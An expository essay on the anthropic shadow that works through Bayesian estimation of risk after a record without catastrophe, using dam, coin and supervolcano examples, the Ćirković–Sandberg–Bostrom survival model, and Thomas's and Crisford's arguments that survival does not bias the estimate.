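# What survival so far says about catastrophic risk: the anthropic shadow and the absence of past catastrophe

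## What a record without catastrophe says about risk

The anthropic shadow is the set of past events that nobody could find in their own history because those events would have prevented them from existing. For example, if an asteroid impact had sterilised the Earth, no geologist would be alive to date the crater. The name comes from a 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and authors have since disagreed about what people can conclude from having survived so far. Some hold that a past without such events is little or no evidence that they are rare. Others, including Thomas (2024) in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, treat survival as ordinary evidence of safety.

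Both camps build on the statistics of events that have not happened yet. Surgeons use these methods to estimate the risk of complications they have never seen, and engineers use them for structures that are still standing. The same methods apply to AI systems that have run for some years without a serious incident. They don't require a philosophy of observers, and one small example illustrates most of them.

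### Genuine chances and unknown constants

Engineers have built a dam to a new design. Its yearly risk of failure is either 1% or 10%, and they have no reason to favour one figure over the other, so they give each a credence (a degree of belief) of one half. They put the probability of failure in the first year at 5.5%, the average of the two. The dam then stands for thirty years without failing.

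If the yearly risk is 1%, the probability of thirty safe years in a row is 0.99^30, or about 74%. If the yearly risk is 10%, the probability is 0.90^30, or about 4.2%. The safe run is therefore about 17 times as probable if the risk is 1% as it is if the risk is 10%. The engineers began with even odds between the two figures, so they should now favor 1% by about 17 to 1, which is a credence of about 95%. Their probability of a failure in year thirty-one should now be 0.946 × 1% + 0.054 × 10%, or about 1.5%.

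If the engineers instead knew from the start that the yearly chance of failure was exactly 5.5%, their forecast for the first year would be the same as before, but it would still be 5.5% after thirty safe years. A run that long has a probability of about 18%, so they would have been fairly lucky, but they would have no reason to think the next year was any safer.

In the original example, the risk is an unknown constant that people can learn about. In the altered example, it is a probability that belongs to the process itself, like the chance that a fair coin lands heads. A forecaster who quotes "5.5%" may mean either. A fair coin that decides between the 1% risk and the 10% risk can illustrate the difference. If someone tosses it once, on the day the dam opens, every safe year is a clue to how it landed. If someone tosses it afresh every January, the chance of failure is 5.5% each year whatever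 happened before, so people can learn nothing about next year's risk from thirty safe years.

Engineers call uncertainty about an unknown constant epistemic and uncertainty from genuine chance aleatory, after the Latin for dice. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, draw the line pragmatically: uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and aleatory if not. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, stress that the two usually occur together. Wind on a building is random, but engineers learn the statistics of that randomness from past measurements, so, as Li and colleagues point out, more data improves the model of the wind without making the wind less random. The dam also involves both kinds of uncertainty, because even if the engineers became certain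 that the risk was 1%, they would not know which year would be the bad one.

### Likelihood and Bayes's rule

The figures of 74% and 4.2% are likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Likelihoods need not add up to 100%, since each belongs to a different hypothesis, and a likelihood of 74% does not mean that the hypothesis has a 74% probability of being true. To get from the one to the other takes Bayes's rule, which for a hypothesis H and evidence E reads:

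Pr(H | E) = Pr(E | H) × Pr(H) / Pr(E)

Pr(H) is the credence in H before the evidence (the prior), Pr(H | E) is the credence after it (the posterior), and Pr(E | H) is the likelihood. Pr(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses. For the dam, the posterior is 0.740 × 0.5 / (0.740 × 0.5 + 0.042 × 0.5), or 0.946.

The rule is easier to follow year by year as odds. Each safe year multiplies the odds in favour of the low figure by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Ten safe years raise the credence in the 1% risk from 50% to 72% and lower the forecast for the next year from 5.5% to 3.5%. After a hundred safe years, the credence is above 99.9% and the forecast is barely above 1%. The forecast can never fall below 1%, because the engineers gave no credence to any smaller figure. A single failure divides the odds by ten, which undoes about 24 safe years.

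The result also depends on the prior. Engineers who started out 90% confident in the 10% figure would still give it about a one-in-three probability after the same thirty years, and their forecast for the next year would be about 4%. The rule also explains why the estimate didn't change when the engineers knew the chance to be 5.5%, because they had no other hypothesis to weigh against it.

Most real cases have a range of candidate values instead of two. Thomas uses the example of a coin of unknown bias that lands heads in 40% of flips. The likelihood is highest for a 40% chance of heads, and the peak narrows as the flips accumulate. By the formula he uses, the hypothesis that the coin is fair has about two-thirds of the peak likelihood after 20 flips, 30% after 60, and about one three-thousandth after 400. After enough flips, anyone whose prior ruled out no value should be confident that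 the chance of heads is close to the observed frequency.

The same holds when the observed frequency is zero. Someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row should become confident that its chance of heads is close to zero. But a chance can't be lower than zero, so, Thomas adds, the observed frequency is probably an underestimate. This is true of any coin and has nothing to do with who survives to observe it. In practice, though, zero is a poor estimate of how large the risk is.

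### From zero events to a number

Medical statisticians often answer with an upper bound, the rule of three. Let p be the probability of the event in each of n independent trials. The probability that no event occurs in any of them is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. If the risk were any larger, the chance of a clean record would have been less than one in twenty.

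Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. Quigley, Revie and Dawson give a typical use in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. A hospital moves 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors and sees no cardiac arrests. It may conclude that the risk is no greater than about 3%. For the dam, thirty safe years give an upper bound of 10% a year. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a 10% annual risk gave thirty safe years a probability of just under 5%.

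The derivation depends on several assumptions. The risk must be the same in every trial. If the dam is ageing, thirty years without a failure are weak evidence about the next year. The trials must be independent, because if one shared cause would make all of them fail together, a hundred trials may provide little more evidence than one. Someone must have been in a position to notice an event had it occurred. And the n trials must not have been selected because they contained no events. The "95%" describes how often the method gives a bound that holds. Turning it into a probability about this particular risk requires a prior. A uniform prior between 0 and 1 gives nearly the same bound.

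An upper bound is also a poor best guess. Quigley and colleagues describe a hospital that changes its treatment of sepsis, for which a national audit had put the risk of an avoidable death at 1%. After the change, the hospital sees no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6%, which suggests the new procedure could be six times as dangerous as the old. Their own formula for a best estimate after zero events, 2/(5n), gives 0.8%, a slight improvement. They also warn that combining several such bounds in one calculation compounds the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly argues that this kind of caution can backfire when the numbers are used in a decision: "It is better to be candid than conservative." Being candid here means putting what one already knows into a prior and using the whole posterior.

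For events that can strike at any time, a convenient prior is the gamma distribution. Write λ for the unknown yearly rate. A gamma prior gives each value of λ a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), where a and b are positive numbers that the analyst chooses, and its mean is a/b. If the rate is λ, the probability of no event in T years is e^(−λT). Bayes's rule says to multiply the two, which gives λ^(a−1) × e^(−(b+T)λ). This is another gamma distribution with b + T where b used to be, so the new mean is

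a / (b + T)

One can treat the prior as *a* events observed in *b* imaginary years, and then add *T* real years without an event. A large *b* means a firm prior, which a short record barely changes. The priors in the table all start from the dam's average rate of 5.5% a year and differ only in how firm they are.

| Prior | Mean at the start | After 30 years without an event | After 100 years without an event |
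|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b ≈ 9 | 5.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| a = 1, b ≈ 18 | 5.5% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| a = 5, b ≈ 91 | 5.5% | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| a = 55, b = 1,000 | 5.5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

As a and b grow together, the prior concentrates around a single value, and in the limit the analyst again has a known chance that no record can change. The difference between a genuine chance and an unknown constant is therefore a matter of degree here, and it depends on how much the prior lets the analyst learn from the record.

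An analyst who claims to know nothing still has to choose a prior. In *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg estimates the yearly probability of nuclear war from seventy years without one, leaving out 1945. He starts from a prior that treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally credible, and gets a mean of about 1.4% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.07% to 4.1%. Another standard "uninformative" prior, which puts more weight near 0 and near 1, would give half that mean. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the general criticism that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when the count is zero. Here the difference is tolerable for most purposes. Sandberg separately cautions that his estimate does not account for selection effects.

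### How the record reached its reader

The engineers learned from thirty safe years because they would have been looking at that dam's record whether or not it was clean. A salesman, by contrast, might have a catalogue of 1,000 such dams, all built thirty years ago and with the same unknown yearly risk. About 740 of them have never failed if the risk is 1%, and about 42 if it is 10%. Either way, he shows his customer one that never failed. The likelihood of being shown a clean record is therefore practically 1 on both hypotheses, and the customer's credence in each should stay at 50%. If the customer had picked a dam at random thirty years ago and now found that it had never failed, the same record would have favoured the 1% hypothesis by the full factor of 17.

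An observation selection effect is a distortion that arises because evidence reaches people only if some condition was met. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the opening chapter of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), gives an example from finance. Studies of long-run returns on shares rely mostly on the American and British exchanges, which have traded continuously for over a century. Wars, revolutions and currency collapses destroyed exchanges elsewhere along with their records, so an investor who reads only the surviving records may expect returns that are too high. Bostrom himself reserves the term for cases where the condition is the observer's own existence. The reasoning about exchanges applies to those cases only if the sample arose in a similar way, which is disputed.

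The standard illustration is a fishing net, and it goes back to the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington. In his version, reproduced in a University of St Andrews collection of his sayings, a student of fish casts a net, finds nothing in it shorter than two inches, and concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. In Thomas's version, Sarah fishes a pond with a net whose holes are six inches wide and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns little or nothing about small fish, because they would have slipped through. This depends on her knowing the size of the holes. If she had no idea, catching only large fish would be some evidence that the pond held no small ones.

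Thomas then changes the story so that Sarah knows someone designed the net to catch every fish in this particular pond. The wide holes are now strong evidence that the pond has no small fish, because a designer who had small fish to catch would have made the holes narrower. Sarah's catch is the same as before, and she still could not have caught a small fish.

Likelihoods show where the difference lies. Sarah has two pieces of evidence, the holes and the catch, and the likelihood of both together is

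Pr(holes | H) × Pr(catch | holes, H)

where H is a hypothesis about the pond. Once the holes are given, a catch of only large fish is certain whether or not small fish exist, so the catch favours neither hypothesis. Everything depends on Pr(holes | H). For a net that Sarah happened to have in the shed it is the same whatever lives in the pond. For a net made to suit the pond it is high if there are no small fish and close to zero if there are many. Thomas draws the moral that the impossibility of having found other evidence "is not important in itself", since it is present in both stories and the right conclusions differ.

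He treats survivorship bias, the error of taking those who survived a danger as typical of all who faced it, in the same way. In his example, David wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart, so he seeks out ten centenarians who follow one. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but David has learned almost nothing about the diet, because he could presumably have found ten such centenarians even if it were quite unhealthy. Now suppose he had instead chosen ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had lived to 100. If, for illustration, the probability of reaching 100 is 2% when the diet is good for the heart and 1% when it is not, then all ten reaching 100 is 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable if the diet is good. David meets ten healthy centenarians in both cases, but what he can infer from them depends on how they were selected.

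The situation of people who look back over the Earth's history partly resembles each version of David's study. Extinct species can't study their own past, so every such history that anyone reads is free of fatal catastrophes, just as every centenarian is free of fatal heart attacks. Bostrom imagines asking all the intelligent beings in the cosmos whether intelligent life evolved on their planet. All of them would say yes, and their answers would not show whether it evolves easily. But nobody picked the Earth by searching for a planet that had survived, as David searched for people who had reached 100. Thomas grants that neither version of the study matches the situation exactly, and that only a closer look can tell which is the better guide, the one in which David sought out centenarians or the one in which he chose young people at random and they all happened to live to 100.

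## The argument that survival hides past risk

Authors who think the anthropic shadow biases risk estimates believe that people who study the Earth's history are in the same position as David when he sought out his ten centenarians.

One early version of the argument concerns particle accelerators. Physicists had examined the fear that collisions in the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven might destroy the Earth. One feared disaster was vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a state of lower energy and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, far more often than the collider does. Life has survived these natural collisions for nearly 4 billion years, which might suggest that they are safe. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, reject this reassurance. In their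 view, survival does not even seem to rule out the possibility that vacuum decay sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years and that the Earth has simply been lucky.

If sterilisation strikes at random once every 10,000 years on average, the probability that a given planet escapes for 4 billion years is e^(−400,000), which is a decimal point followed by more than 170,000 zeros. A likelihood that small would ordinarily be enough to reject a hypothesis. The dam engineers turned against the 10% figure on a likelihood of 4.2%. But no observers live on the planets that perished, so however few planets escape, everyone who considers the question lives on one that did. On this view, the likelihood that matters is the probability that observers find their own planet intact, which is 1 whether sterilisation strikes every 10,000 years or never. This assumes a universe so large that some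 planet escapes even at those odds. Tegmark and Bostrom claim only that survival alone cannot refute the hypothesis. They don't believe it, and they use the dates at which planets form to derive a limit of about one such event per billion years.

### A model with one catastrophe

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, turned the idea into a formula. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković 2007) responds to the "rare Earth" hypothesis that complex life is very rare in the galaxy. Supporters of the hypothesis point out that Earth's past catastrophes were mild enough to spare life and violent enough to make room for new species. For example, the asteroid that struck at Chicxulub in Mexico about 65 million years ago was between 10 and 20 km wide, and a much smaller or larger one would probably not have led to humans by now. Such a history looks extraordinarily lucky.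 Ćirković replies that observers always find a history that allowed them to exist, so their own history is a poor guide to what happens on a typical planet.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, made the same model the basis of a general warning about risk estimates. It concerns a single stretch of past time and a single type of catastrophe. Their example is a supervolcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago. Let P be the probability that the catastrophe happens during this stretch, and let Q be the probability that humans survive it if it does. There are three possible histories:

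- No catastrophe happens, and there are observers today. The probability is 1 − P.
- The catastrophe happens and humans survive. The probability is P × Q.
- The catastrophe happens and humans die out. The probability is P × (1 − Q).

Observers exist today only in the histories without a catastrophe or with a survivable one, which together have a probability of 1 − P + PQ. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the catastrophe lies in the past, given that there are observers to look back, is

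Pr(catastrophe | observers) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose that the probability of an eruption, P, is 0.5 and the probability of surviving one, Q, is 0.1, the values in both papers. Of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and the inhabitants survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with observers. Only 50 of these, or about 9.1%, have had an eruption, although the true probability of one is 50%.

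The authors measure the gap with an "overconfidence parameter", η (the Greek letter eta), which is the true probability divided by the probability among survivors:

η = P / [PQ / (1 − P + PQ)] = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

In the example, η is 0.55/0.1, or 5.5. If the eruption is rarer, with P at 0.01 and Q still at 0.1, η is 0.991/0.1, or about 9.9. Out of 10,000 planets, 9,900 have no eruption, and 10 of the 100 that have one survive. The true probability of an eruption is 1%, but only 10 of the 9,910 surviving planets, or about 0.1%, have had one.

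The formula can be rearranged as η = P + (1 − P)/Q. For a rare catastrophe, P is close to zero and η is close to 1/Q. If one in ten such catastrophes leaves survivors, survivors find about a tenth of the true number. As Q shrinks towards zero, (1 − P)/Q grows without limit, and so does η.

| Chance of surviving the catastrophe (Q) | Survivors with one in their past, if P = 50% | η | Survivors with one in their past, if P = 1% | η |
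|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 | 0.5% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.5 | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| 1% | 0.99% | 50.5 | 0.01% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 500.5 | 0.001% | 990 |

When Q is zero, no survivor has the catastrophe in their past, whatever the value of P. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to extinguish humanity, people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". Sandberg summarizes the general lesson as "The world will look safer the more dangerous it is." This is true when "more dangerous" means that catastrophes are deadlier. If eruptions become more frequent but no deadlier, survivors find more of them in their past.

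The 2010 paper also sketches a model with N occasions on which a disaster could strike. In the notation used so far, the probability that observers exist and find exactly k disasters in their past is

(N choose k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(N−k) × Q^k

where "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k occasions out of N. The last factor, Q^k, is the probability of surviving all k disasters. Adding up the expression for every k from 0 to N gives the probability that there are any observers at all, (1 − P + PQ)^N. With four occasions and the same P and Q as before, this is 0.55^4, or about 9%. An average planet has two disasters in four occasions, counting those that killed everyone as if the series had continued. Survivors find an average of 0.36. The shortfall is again a factor of 5.5, since each occasion works like the single one in the simpler model.

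### Past and future

A large asteroid might be as likely to hit the Earth in the next million years as it was in the last million. But people today can only look back on a million years that allowed them to exist. Ćirković describes this as a broken symmetry. A large catastrophe could happen tomorrow, but people can't expect to find traces of one that happened yesterday, because it would have prevented them from being here. In the popular essay *None Dare Call Them Catastrophes*, Ćirković concludes that people systematically underestimate future catastrophes.

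In their 2010 paper, Ćirković and colleagues describe the asymmetry as a difference between two distributions. One gives the chances of catastrophe in nature, which depend on such things as how many asteroids and comets cross the Earth's orbit. The other gives the traces that geologists find, such as craters and shocked glass, after some have been lost. Forecasting requires the first. Everyone accepts that erosion destroys traces and that scientists must allow for it. Ćirković and colleagues argue that scientists must also allow for catastrophes that would have left no scientists to study them.

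Ćirković and colleagues picture a chart of every possible past catastrophe, with date on one axis and severity on the other. A diagonal boundary marks off the anthropic shadow, the region of events too severe and too recent to be compatible with observers today. The boundary slopes because life needs time to recover, which seems to take tens of millions of years after a mass extinction. A catastrophe therefore need not end all observers permanently to lie in the shadow. The Chicxulub impact probably made the Earth unsuitable for the evolution of intelligent life for some millions of years, but it happened long enough ago for humans to appear. A similar catastrophe much closer to the present could have prevented anyone from being here now. An impact by a body 100 km wide would have done so at any time in roughly the last 545 million years. Ćirković and colleagues argue that the absence of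 such an impact from the record therefore doesn't show that its probability is tiny.

They see a possible illustration in the Earth's known craters. On their plot of crater size against age, the corner for large, recent craters is empty apart from Chicxulub. This is weak evidence, because very large impacts are rare and the corner may be nearly empty by chance. In the online discussion *Anthropic shadow or the dark dusk of disaster*, one reader plotted the data again, corrected several misread ages and sizes, and found only a faint sign of a shadow. Another commenter showed that a slope in the reader's earlier plots came from the logarithmic time axis, which produces a slope even when craters are spread evenly over time. The mathematical argument does not depend on the craters, but they do little to confirm that the effect is large on Earth.

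The Earth's prospects could also be fairly good even if the shadow is strong. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, imagines a random process that sterilises half of all Earth-like planets every 100 million years. The Earth's chance of surviving for 4.5 billion years, or 45 such periods, would be 1 in 2^45, about 1 in 35 trillion. If the process instead sterilised half of them every 10 million years, that chance would be about 1 in 10^135, but the Earth would still have an even chance of lasting another 10 million years. Turchin estimates that in most plausible cases the shadow shortens the Earth's expected future as a habitable planet by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years.

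Turchin worries more about what he calls anthropic fragility. In a purely random process, a long lucky run doesn't make the next year any more dangerous. But some dangers build up, like the pressure in a balloon. If the Earth has been lucky with one of these, it may be close to an unknown threshold, and a small human action could push it over. Turchin's main example is runaway global warming. This argument adds an assumption that is not in the P–Q model, where P and Q are constant and human actions do not affect them.

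### Impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars

Ćirković and colleagues expect the bias only where a hazard could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, its frequency is uncertain enough, and estimates of that frequency rest largely on records from Earth. They list impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nearby stellar explosions and very strong solar flares, which meet these conditions to varying degrees.

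The Moon's craters offer a check on the Earth's impact record. Sandberg notes that they lack the bias, apart from differences that arise because the Moon is a different kind of body. Ćirković and colleagues accept this in theory but see two practical obstacles. Scientists could not precisely date a large set of lunar craters, and most of the large craters come from an unusual period of bombardment about 4 billion years ago. They also concede that direct searches for near-Earth asteroids now matter more than craters for estimating the present danger. The anthropic shadow could still hide a population of dark bodies that telescopes have missed.

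Supervolcanoes are, in their view, perhaps the best example of a global catastrophe that begins on Earth. Geologists have suggested that massive volcanism caused the extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 251 million years ago, which killed up to 96% of non-bacterial species. The Toba eruption may have reduced the human population to about 1,000, though Ćirković himself calls this hypothesis speculative. No neighbouring planet records the Earth's eruptions, so we can't check the Earth's volcanic record against outside evidence, as we can for impacts.

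Stellar explosions are easier to study without relying on Earth's own record. A supernova (the explosion of a star) or a gamma-ray burst (a brief, very energetic flash from a cosmic explosion) could damage life on Earth from a distance. Astronomers can reduce the bias by counting such explosions in other galaxies, where they pose no threat to Earth. They can also use knowledge of the Sun's neighbourhood to estimate the risk from a passing star or black hole without relying on the Earth's survival.

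Bostrom's two papers differ in emphasis here. Tegmark and Bostrom stated that scientists already have good direct measurements, free of selection effects, of impacts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. Five years later, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom listed all three as subject to the shadow and expressed reservations about how much outside evidence helps. If the earlier assessment is right, the shadow matters little in practice for these hazards, even if the argument is sound.

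The argument is strongest for vacuum decay, where Q is zero and nobody can see the destruction happen elsewhere before it arrives, because it travels at the speed of light. In 1983, the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that accelerators are safe because the Earth and the Moon have survived cosmic rays for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this survival is no reassurance, since vacuum decay anywhere nearby would have destroyed the Moon and its observers together. They accept that accelerators cause far fewer risky collisions than nature does, but they object to using survival to show that the natural rate of vacuum decay is low.

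### The argument in numbered premises

Without the details of particular hazards, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some types of catastrophe rarely or never leave observers. Survivors' pasts therefore contain fewer of them, on average, than the true rate would produce.
2. Everyone who studies the past is a survivor.
3. People estimate the rate of these catastrophes from how often they find them in their own past.
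4. Therefore, their estimate is too low, and the deadlier the catastrophe, the larger the error.

Premise 1 follows from the P–Q model whenever the catastrophe is possible but not certain and Q is below 1. Sandberg illustrates the same effect with aircraft in the Second World War. Officers had counted the bullet holes in the planes that came back, and the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where those planes had no holes, because planes hit there had not returned. Premise 2 is hard to deny. The aircraft analogy is imperfect, though, because the air force knew how many planes it had sent out and nobody has such a list of planets. Premise 3 is true of some hazards and much less true of others, as the example of stellar explosions shows.

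Turchin gives a longer version, but it assumes that intelligent life is rare because many types of catastrophe could kill it. Someone who doubts that the universe is so dangerous has no reason to accept this assumption. The version above is stronger because it requires no view about how common catastrophes are.

The remaining step is from the premises to the conclusion. Premise 1 is about an average over many survivors, while the conclusion is about what particular people should believe about a rate they don't know.

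### Two senses of "biased"

Survivors' estimates of P can be biased on average. The test is to fix the true value of P, imagine many histories, discard those without survivors, and average the survivors' estimates. If survivors estimate P by how often the catastrophe appears in their past, their average is too low, as the P–Q model proves. With P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, survivors who pooled their records would estimate P at 1/11.

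A belief can also be biased in the sense that the person who holds it ought to correct it. Here the survivor does not know P and must infer it from a single record. The 2010 paper moves quickly between these two senses. It describes the "actual probability" of the eruption as 5.5 times "our initial estimate", but nobody in the model estimates P. Its value is fixed at the start, and 1/11 is the probability that an eruption happened, given that value. Thomas finds the passage hard to interpret for this reason. He distinguishes the frequency a survivor should expect to find if P is known from the value of P a survivor should infer if the frequency is known.

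Both senses apply to a faulty kitchen scale. If the scale always shows 100 grams too little, its readings are too low on average, and the cook should add 100 grams. Only one sense applies to the engineers' forecast for the dam. After thirty safe years, they put the risk of failure in the next year at about 1.5%. If the true risk is 10%, this is much too low, and their forecast would be too low in every possible history, because they always give some weight to the 1% figure. The forecast is therefore too low on average if the risk is 10%. But the engineers have no reason to raise it, since it already takes into account the possibility that the risk is 10%.

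To make the survivors' case like that of the kitchen scale, a defender of the shadow can treat survival as given, so that it carries no information about P. A survivor with a long record then asks which value of P would lead survivors to expect the frequency f that they actually found. Setting f equal to PQ/(1 − P + PQ) and solving for P gives a correction:

P = f / (Q + (1 − Q) × f)

If Q is 0.1, a survivor who finds eruptions in one period out of eleven should correct this to a true rate of one in two. A record without catastrophes also becomes much weaker evidence of a low rate. For the dam, thirty safe years favoured a risk of 1% over a risk of 10% by a factor of 17. If these are instead the rates of a catastrophe that leaves survivors one time in ten, and survival is taken as given, thirty periods without a catastrophe favour the lower rate by a factor of only about 1.35. If the catastrophe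 never leaves survivors, the factor is exactly 1 and the record is not evidence for either rate over the other, as Tegmark and Bostrom claimed about sterilisation.

This argument depends on treating survival as given. If P, the probability of catastrophe, is unknown, higher values of P also leave fewer survivors. A commenter in *Anthropic shadow or the dark dusk of disaster* therefore asks why we should imagine many histories with the same P instead of drawing a new P for each history from the range we find credible. Thomas argues that this effect cancels out the tendency of survivors' records to understate P. A defender of the correction must explain why survivors should treat their survival as fixed regardless of the risk, like the holes in the net Sarah happened to have in the shed, which would have been the same whatever lived in the pond.

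## Why the observed frequency may still be a fair estimate

Suppose survivors look back over 22 periods and find two supervolcanic eruptions, and they know that only one eruption in ten leaves anyone alive. They have observed one eruption per eleven periods, which someone who treats survival as given would correct to a true rate of one in two. Thomas thinks the survivors should make no correction and should believe that the rate is about one in eleven. Crisford (2022) argued for the same conclusion two years earlier in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

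Both authors accept that survivors find too few catastrophes in their past on average, as the P–Q model proves, but they object that survival is also evidence for a lower rate. Thomas makes this argument about "potentially omnicidal" events, which he takes, for concreteness, to have a 10% chance of permanently ending life on Earth. The long survival of life is evidence that such events are rare. Once people take that survival as given, the frequency they observe is evidence for a higher true rate. According to Thomas, these two effects cancel, so the record as a whole supports a rate close to the observed one. He thinks defenders of the shadow have concentrated on the upward correction and overlooked the evidence from survival itself.

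### From a coin to a supervolcano

Thomas starts with a case that nobody disputes and changes it in three steps until it becomes the survivors' case. In the first case, Ordinary Coin, Jacob flips a coin n times to learn its unknown bias. If n is large, he should become confident that P, the chance of heads, is close to f, the fraction of flips that land heads.

Barking Dog adds Jacob's dog Gemma, who watches the flips. She never barks at tails, and each time she sees heads she has a known chance Q of keeping quiet. She keeps quiet through the whole series. If Jacob had kept his eyes shut, her silence would have been evidence that the coin seldom lands heads, since such a coin gives her fewer occasions to bark. But he has counted the heads. If there were two and Q is 0.1, the probability of silence is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, whether the coin is fair or lands heads one time in eleven. After k heads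 it is Q^k, which does not depend on P. Jacob should therefore reach the same estimate as he would have without a dog.

Crisford's example has the same structure as Barking Dog, in a setting closer to the one in dispute. Catastrophes strike a planet at random, at an unknown average rate. They never kill everyone, but each has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. After a million years the sky is still blue. The inhabitants would be wrong to raise their estimate of the rate above the frequency in their records on the grounds that planets with blue skies have had fewer catastrophes than average. The rate affects the colour of the sky only through the number of catastrophes, which they have already counted. This is true even though, if the planet's history were rerun many times at the same rate, the inhabitants who ended up under a blue sky would underestimate that rate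 on average.

Crisford finds only one meaningful difference between this mistaken argument and the argument for the shadow, which is that people who study their own past are necessarily survivors, while the inhabitants of this planet could have lived under a green sky. A defender of the shadow has to explain why that difference matters. Burock (2025) supports Crisford's analogy in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, arguing more generally that the structure of such inferences applies to any set of things whose selection is uncertain and has nothing to do with observers in particular.

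In The Martians, a supervolcano on Earth replaces the coin. It erupts with probability P before each generation of Earthlings, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Mars has a parallel series of generations with no risk of extinction. Jill, the nth Martian, learns that eruptions on Earth have occurred with frequency f and that none was fatal. She would have been there to study the Earth whatever had happened to it, just as Jacob would still have been there if Gemma had barked. But a fatal eruption, unlike Gemma's barking, affects how many people ever live.

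This could matter to people who start by imagining they don't know who they are. Suppose they give equal credence to a world of 10 people and a world of 100, and know that Jacob lives in both, but not whether they are Jacob. The probability of being Jacob is 1/10 in the small world and 1/100 in the large one, so if they learn that they are Jacob, they should favour the small world by 10 to 1. If a coin toss determines the population, and heads makes it smaller, learning that they are Jacob also makes heads more probable. People who gave heads its known chance before learning who they were would have to give it a different probability afterwards.

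Thomas answers that people should match their credences to known chances in ordinary situations, where they know who they are. Otherwise, to estimate a coin's bias, they would first have to work out how the flips might affect the size of the population. He isn't troubled by what this implies for someone with no idea of who, where or when they are, but he expects this step to be controversial. The well-known rules for reasoning about one's own place in the world treat population size differently, although Taylor (2023), in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, argues that even the self-sampling assumption, one of those rules, doesn't support the shadow.

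In Supervolcano, Jack, the nth Earthling, takes Jill's place. He examines the same record, but a fatal eruption would have prevented him from existing. If the shadow distorts anything, Jack and Jill should end up with different beliefs about P. To show that they shouldn't, Thomas lists what they know. Both know how eruptions work, what Q is, and the history of the two planets, including the frequency of eruptions and that Jack and Jill exist. Each also knows "I exist" and "I am either Jack or Jill". The only relevant thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is "I am Jack". Given what they both know, this would bear on P only if it were more probable for some values of P than for others. But whatever P is, the shared evidence leaves the same two possibilities, being Jack and being Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why P should make either more probable.

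One might object that Jack could have known without examining any rocks that no eruption had been fatal, whereas Jill had to find out. Thomas responds that Jack and Jill have the same grounds for believing it: a fatal eruption would have ended the series, and the series has reached an nth Earthling. Before he had any evidence, Jack didn't know that he lived on Earth, so for all he knew, he might have been Jill.

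A defender of the shadow can point out that real humans have no Martian counterparts, and may deny that Jack could have been Jill because he could only ever have existed on Earth. But the defender still has to say which part of Jack's evidence makes the difference. Jack's inability to find a fatal eruption isn't enough, because Sarah couldn't have caught a small fish with either of her nets, and one of them still gave her strong evidence that the pond had no small fish.

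### The same likelihood, divided in two ways

Suppose there were k eruptions in n periods and none was fatal. One way to calculate the probability of this evidence is to take the number of eruptions first:

Pr(k eruptions, none fatal | P) = Pr(k eruptions | P) × Pr(none fatal | k eruptions, P)

= [(n choose k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k)] × Q^k

The part in square brackets is the likelihood for an ordinary coin. Since Q^k is the same for every value of P, it cancels when survivors compare one value with another. Once they know how many eruptions there were, they learn nothing more about P from the fact that none was fatal.

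The other way is to take survival first:

Pr(k eruptions, none fatal | P) = Pr(none fatal | P) × Pr(k eruptions | none fatal, P)

= (1 − P + PQ)^n × [(n choose k) × p₀^k × (1 − p₀)^(n−k)]

Here p₀ stands for PQ/(1 − P + PQ), the average frequency of eruptions that survivors find. Both factors now depend on P. The probability of survival, (1 − P + PQ)^n, shrinks as P grows, so it favours low values of P. The part in square brackets is largest when p₀ equals the observed frequency, which requires P to be higher than that frequency. But the product is the same as before, so these two effects cancel and leave the ordinary coin's likelihood.

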